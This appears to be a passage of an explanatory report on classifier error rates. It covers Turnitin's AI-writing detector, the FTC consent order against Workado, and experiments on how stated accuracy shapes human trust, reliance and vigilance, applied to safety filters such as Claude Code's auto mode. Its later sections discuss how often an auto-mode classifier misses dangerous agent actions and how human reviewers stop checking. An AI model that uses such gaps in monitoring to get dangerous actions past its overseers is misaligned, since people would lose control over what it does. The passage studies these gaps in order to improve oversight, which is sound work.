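Turnitin has consistently told universities not to treat a score as proof. At launch, Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) stated that instructors should not use the percentage as the sole basis for action. When universities began to switch the detector off, Chechitelli replied that they should not use it to penalise students automatically, according to DailyAI's *US colleges discourage use of Turnitin's AI detection feature*. The company publishes a rate that sounds like a guarantee but leaves universities to deal with false positives.

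Some universities kept the detector and use its score to decide which papers deserve a closer look. An error rate of one in ten flags may be acceptable for that purpose. The University of Melbourne allows staff to consult the detector but requires other evidence before they make an allegation. It advises them to focus on scores of 20% or more in papers of over 300 words, and to be careful with assignments that call for formulaic writing. The University of Southern Mississippi also tells staff that the output cannot stand alone as evidence, and adds an upper length limit of 30,000 words. Geneva College, an example in Bassett and colleagues' article, investigates any paper with a score of 25% or more.

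Washington State's experience raises doubts about how well such a rule works. The university already prohibited findings based only on a detector when it cancelled the software. Yet in a third of the AI cases its hearing boards heard between 2023 and 2025, the board found the student not responsible because no other evidence supported the detector's result. The rule protected those students from punishment, but they still faced an accusation. That third is not a false-positive rate, since the boards did not establish who had written the papers.

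Some of the university's teaching staff thought cancelling was the wrong response. In a forum post in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, they objected that the memo relied on misuses the university had already banned. They had found the detector useful as a prompt to compare a paper with the student's earlier writing. They also asked what data supported the claim that students were increasingly distressed. Davis replied by citing complaints from students who felt wrongly accused and the many similar universities that do not use detectors.

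Without the detector, instructors will probably rely more on their own impressions, which may be less accurate. Davis cites research in which even experts wrongly judged 4% or more of human-written texts to be AI-generated, which he acknowledges is higher than Turnitin's rate. The university answers that suspicion alone, whether from a person or a program, is not enough for a finding.

Requiring further evidence helps only if that evidence is independent of the score. Bassett and colleagues warn that after a flag, staff tend to look for features they associate with AI, such as formulaic phrases or near-perfect grammar. If the detector responded to the same features, finding them again adds little. A student's inability to explain the paper's argument would be better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the style of the text.

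Several universities have dropped the detector for reasons that a lower error rate would not address. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) announced that the Australian university would disable it from 1 January 2026 to foster "trust and clarity", and did not cite an error rate. Curtin's guide for educators starts from the position that staff cannot reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised work. The University of New England, also in Australia, switched the detector off in February 2026 because the university now allows unrestricted AI use in some tasks and holds the others under controlled conditions.

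The University of Waterloo, in Canada, did object to the detector's errors and stopped using the feature in September 2025. According to Mount Royal University, the detector had labelled human-written text as 100% AI-generated in Waterloo's internal tests. Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) also cites bias and the cost of the tool. A few such errors are compatible with Turnitin's claimed rate of under 1%, but they show that the detector can be wrong even when it gives a very high score.

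### Workado's advertised accuracy of 98 percent

Universities had to judge for themselves whether Turnitin's figure was reliable, but a regulator intervened over another company's detector. Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human-written from AI-generated text with over 98% accuracy. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim.

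The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing content, but that developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing. It also reports that testing on non-academic text found an accuracy of about 53%. If half of the test items were human-written, that would be little better than chance. If all of them were AI-generated, as the FTC's analysis suggests, 53% would be the detector's recall, and the test would not measure how often it wrongly flags human writing.

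The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order settled the allegations by agreement, so no court ruled on them, and it binds only Workado. But the order treats an advertised error rate as a factual claim that the vendor must be able to prove for the kind of text its customers will submit.

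Turnitin's claim about documents is better supported than Workado's was. Turnitin tested it on more than 700,000 papers of the kind that universities submit, and its white paper explains that the company rejects accuracy as a measure because it is too easy to manipulate. The 4% figure for sentences is less well supported, since neither of Chechitelli's posts describes the mix of documents that produced it. Much of the confusion would remain under an evidence requirement, because the requirement applies to what vendors advertise, and universities were the ones who reported "less than 1%" as "at least 1%" and a threshold as 98% confidence.

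## Experiments on how a stated accuracy changes trust and reliance

Universities that dropped Turnitin's detector usually had several reasons, so their decisions do not show how much the published error rate mattered. Researchers can isolate the effect of a stated error rate in experiments by giving different people different figures for the same system.

The experiments measure different responses. Trust is what people say they think of a system, reliance is whether they follow its output, and vigilance is whether they keep checking it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully. But a moderator may say she distrusts a filter and still accept everything it passes because she has no time to read it. Another may act on every flag and also check a sample of what the filter let through.

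### Different figures for the same predictions

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and told the others that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of cases in an earlier test. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 dates, a screen showed people their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

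Yin and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the model's, including those where the person already agreed. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the model's answer. Someone who disagrees with the model on 6 of 20 dates and switches to its answer on 3 of them has an agreement of 85% and a switch rate of 50%. At the end, people also rated their trust in the model from one to ten.

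The table shows how much of the variation between people the stated accuracy explained, a measure of effect size called η².

| Measure | Before people saw the model's score | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch rate | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The stated accuracy had a clear effect at first, but most of the differences between people had other causes. Before they saw a score from 20 predictions, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. Those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those told nothing. Seeing the score shrank the effect to about a fifth of its original size, though it remained statistically significant. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, but nobody could earn more than $4 from it.

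Yin and colleagues then varied the model's score. In a second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% produced more reliance than one of 60% after the model scored 100%, but the difference was not detectable after it scored 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this wider gap affected reliance even after a score of 55%. Poor performance therefore seems to weaken the influence of a stated accuracy without removing it.

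People may give a short trial too much weight. Over 20 predictions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will score 70% or lower about a fifth of the time, and 90% or higher about as often. Yin and colleagues warn that people could wrongly lose trust in an accurate model because of a few early mistakes.

Later work supports the main result. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task and added a confidence score to each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy both affected trust and reliance. The confidence scores changed how likely people thought the model was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Yin worked on both studies and they used the same task, so the second confirms the finding but doesn't show that it applies to other tasks.

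### An AI that is right one time in five

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy disclosure on a different task, lie detection. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth in each transcript, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, for an accuracy of 20%, 40% or 60%. Half the participants learned this figure before deciding whether to switch, but none learned which of the AI's guesses were right.

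| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Disclosing the accuracy made people switch less often to the two weaker AIs, but had no significant effect for the 60% one. People's expectations probably explain the difference. Those who did not know the accuracy expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had, so only people told the lower figures had reason to expect less. This fits the speed-dating result, where people told nothing about the model behaved like those told 60% or 70%.

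Whether disclosure improved decisions is less clear. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that it protected people from the weakest AI. Without disclosure, switching lowered people's accuracy by five points from their initial guesses, while informed people's accuracy stayed level. But the two groups finished with nearly the same accuracy, 26% and 25%, because the uninformed group had started ahead. For the 40% AI, informed participants finished with significantly higher accuracy, but they had also started about two points ahead.

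People also used the stated accuracy poorly. Those told that the AI was right about three of the five could have reached 60% accuracy by adopting all its guesses, but they reached only 46%. Overconfidence probably contributed, since people working with this AI were about 60% confident in their own guesses but right about 37% of the time. Those told that the AI was right only once in five still switched to its guess on 14% of transcripts, although their own guesses were right more often.

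This figure was also much easier to use than a published error rate, because Bhattacharya and colleagues told participants exactly how many of the five guesses in front of them were right. A user of Claude Code's auto mode also has to judge whether the published 17% error rate applies to their own work. If people struggle with an exact count, they are unlikely to do better with an estimate.

The value of performance information may also depend on the reader. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), a study of people with different levels of mathematical and technical knowledge, noted that no conclusive evaluation had yet shown whether such information is useful, or to whom. In their review of earlier research, Rechkemmer and Yin cite evidence that people's ability to use confidence scores may vary with their maths and logic skills. They also note that people may follow a wrong recommendation even when the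 accompanying information suggests it is unreliable.

### Errors people see for themselves

In other experiments, people learned about a classifier's errors by seeing them. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed people handwritten digits with the labels a classifier had given them. Participants rated how correct each label was and then answered eight questions about their trust in the system. In the first experiment, with 165 people, the classifier was wrong on 3%, 30% or 60% of the digits. The error rate had a large effect on reported trust (η² = 0.215). Trust was much lower at 30% than at 3%, but hardly changed between 30% and 60%.

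A second experiment, with 184 people, used error rates of 4%, 12%, 20% and 28%. The effect on trust was smaller (η² of 0.08). The error rate also affected how people rated the system's overall correctness, mostly because the 4% group rated it higher than the others did. Much of the fall in trust may therefore occur once errors are more than occasional. If so, a vendor that more than halved its classifier's error rate, from 28% to 12%, might gain little trust.

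In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, trust rose after people learned that the model had been wrong 20% of the time. The difference probably depends on how well people could do the task themselves. Almost anyone can read a handwritten digit, so a classifier that misreads one in five looks incompetent. Only 3.4% of people in the first speed-dating experiment did as well as the model, and the feedback screen showed them both scores. Yin and colleagues found that how people's scores compared with the model's explained most of the changes in trust.

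This comparison may also help explain the "algorithm aversion" that other researchers have reported. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2002 and Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015 in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than people. They also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that a system's failures affect trust more than its successes. Seeing individual mistakes may reduce trust more than reading an overall score that reflects the same number of mistakes.

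Ford and colleagues also found that people became more lenient as errors became more common. On a five-point scale, they rated the correctness of a wrong label at 1.23 when 3% of labels were wrong and 1.93 when 30% were. Human reviewers who count misses for operators may similarly stop recording the milder ones when they see many errors. The evidence is weak, though, because people in the 3% group saw only about one error, which may have been unusually obvious.

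Some errors also lower people's estimates of accuracy more than others. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, asked 225 people to estimate the accuracy of fictional classifiers that sorted sentences by topic. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time but made their mistakes on different sentences. People judged a classifier least accurate when its mistakes were on sentences that were easy to classify, and most accurate when they were on sentences that nobody could classify with certainty. A filter that misses a few blatant threats may therefore seem less accurate than one that misses the same number of borderline insults.

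An earlier experiment used a task closer to safety filtering. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then again with help from one of three classifiers, which were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate. In the 286 responses analysed, participants trusted more accurate classifiers more. Highlighting the words behind a decision reduced trust in the 97% classifier.

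People's reported trust did not always match their behaviour. This study measured behavioural trust by how often people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one. The most accurate classifier gave each person only one opportunity to do so, which makes the measure very imprecise. That imprecision may partly explain the mismatch, but the mismatch is still a reason not to treat a survey about trust as a measure of reliance.

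### False alarms, misses and silence

Most of these experiments don't distinguish between a safety filter's false alarms and its misses, but the two affect people differently. A false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning, while a miss makes them less sure that no warning means no danger. Researchers who study alarms call acting on a warning "compliance" and staying relaxed without one "reliance". The rest of this section uses "reliance" more broadly.

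Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that false alarms mainly reduced people's response to warnings, while misses mainly reduced their confidence that nothing was wrong when the system gave no warning. The two effects were largely independent. A year later, Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both the response to warnings and the confidence when there was no warning, while misses affected only that confidence. They suggested that frequent false alarms had lowered people's trust in the system as a whole.

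*Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) reports an experiment in which people looked for enemy targets in images, much as a drone operator might. The researchers varied the reliability of an automated aid and the type of error it made. They concluded that only a theory in which several separate processes shape trust could explain the results. In a mine-detection task where people received advice from both a human and a machine, the machine's false-alarm rate did not affect how much they trusted it.

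Which error people mind more seems to depend on the task. Yin and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Kay and colleagues, in which people judged whether classifiers were good enough for four hypothetical applications, such as electricity monitoring. People tended to give more weight to recall than to precision, but the weight varied between applications. Kocielnik and colleagues tested an AI that found meeting requests in emails. People thought the version that avoided misses was more accurate than the one that avoided false alarms. A wrong suggestion is easy to delete, but a missed meeting may cause more trouble. Universities using Turnitin's detector worried more about false alarms.

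An operator can tell people how reliable a warning system is instead of leaving them to learn from experience. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the effect of such disclosure with a simulated aid for soldiers that used a device on the rifle to check for a transponder on the target's helmet. People's reliance matched the aid's actual reliability more closely when they knew it. This is better evidence for disclosure than the lie-detection experiment, where informed people switched less often to a weak AI but did not clearly make better decisions.

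Disclosure should matter most for misses, because reviewers learn so little about them from experience. In the million-message example, a reviewer who handles the flags would soon learn that most are wrong and might begin to dismiss them too quickly, but would never see the misses. The stated miss rate might be the reviewer's only reason to check messages the filter had passed.

### Whether people keep checking

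Most of these experiments cannot measure vigilance because participants judged every case themselves. In the speed-dating and lie-detection tasks, they had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and in the study of offensive tweets, they labelled every tweet by hand first. People who use a filter at work seldom do this, since the filter is meant to save them from reading everything.

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters put in less effort when the AI helping them was described as better. A favourable accuracy figure might similarly make people who supervise a filter less vigilant, even if the figure is correct.

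Reduced effort by reviewers can cancel out an improvement in the classifier. In a hypothetical example, a filter misses 5% of harmful messages and a reviewer catches 40% of those misses, so 3% of harmful messages get through. If an improved filter misses 4%, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 10% of the misses, 3.6% get through. Operators should therefore measure the errors of the filter and the reviewer together.

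People may also stop checking even when no accuracy is stated, as the testers in Anthropic's study did when they approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. The experiments on stated accuracy do not show whether a published miss rate would have made those testers more careful.

Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so they can judge how good they are at the task. The operator of a safety filter could ask reviewers to label a sample of messages without seeing the filter's verdicts, then compare their labels with the filter's.

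### How far the results apply to safety filters

Nearly all participants in the experiments on stated accuracy were members of the public doing short, low-stakes tasks. The lie-detection experiment took 29 minutes on average. Yin and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to experts, high-stakes decisions or longer periods of use. Operators also have options that participants did not, such as running their own tests or moving the classifier's threshold. The experiments are therefore better evidence about users and reviewers than about the companies that deploy filters.

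Participants also learned much more about errors than most people who depend on a safety filter do. In the speed-dating experiments, they received the model's score after 20 predictions. In the experiments with digits and tweets, they could judge each answer themselves. By contrast, suppose one in 1,000 actions screened by auto mode is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those. On average, it would miss one dangerous action per 5,900 or so screened, or one every 29 200-action sessions, and the user might not notice it. If the true miss rate were twice as high, there would be a miss about every 15 sessions, and few users could tell the difference.

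The stated accuracy lost most of its influence in the speed-dating experiments because people received a score to replace it. Users of a safety filter rarely receive one, so a published miss rate may influence them for much longer, and could mislead them if the filter got worse. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to adjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates. They can do that only if someone measures the performance and tells them the result.

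How an operator presents the accuracy figure may matter too, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. Yin and colleagues gave a percentage without saying how many cases it came from. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave a count and a percentage together, so their results cannot show which people understand better. Neither team added a confidence interval or gave separate rates for misses and false alarms. Yin and colleagues recommend further research on how different ways of expressing accuracy affect trust.

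### Do people read the figure as a ceiling?

None of these experiments directly tests whether people read a stated miss rate as a guaranteed maximum. The closest evidence comes from the first speed-dating experiment, in which some participants saw a stated accuracy of 95% for a model and then learned that it had scored 80%. If they had read the 95% as a guarantee, they would have expected at most one error in 20 predictions. The model made four, yet they agreed with it more often afterwards.

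These people do not seem to have used the 95% as a reference point either. They had good reason to doubt it, since a model that is right 95% of the time makes four or more errors in 20 predictions only about 1.6% of the time. They appear to have compared the model with themselves instead. Anthropic encouraged the same kind of comparison for auto mode's miss rate.

A large enough shortfall from the stated accuracy may still affect reliance. In the second experiment, some people learned that a model with a stated accuracy of 90% had scored only 55%. Even those who had scored lower than the model did not rely on it significantly more afterwards, although the comparison should have encouraged them to. They may have been reacting to a broken guarantee or to a result far outside the expected range, but the results don't show which.

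A direct test would tell people that a filter misses 5% of harmful messages, then ask how many misses in the next 100 would convince them that something was wrong. Someone who reads the 5% as a maximum would answer six. But chance alone would produce six or more misses about 38% of the time, so that person would often report a problem with a filter that was working as described. Someone who reads the 5% as a reference point and allows for chance might wait for ten, since chance rarely produces that many.
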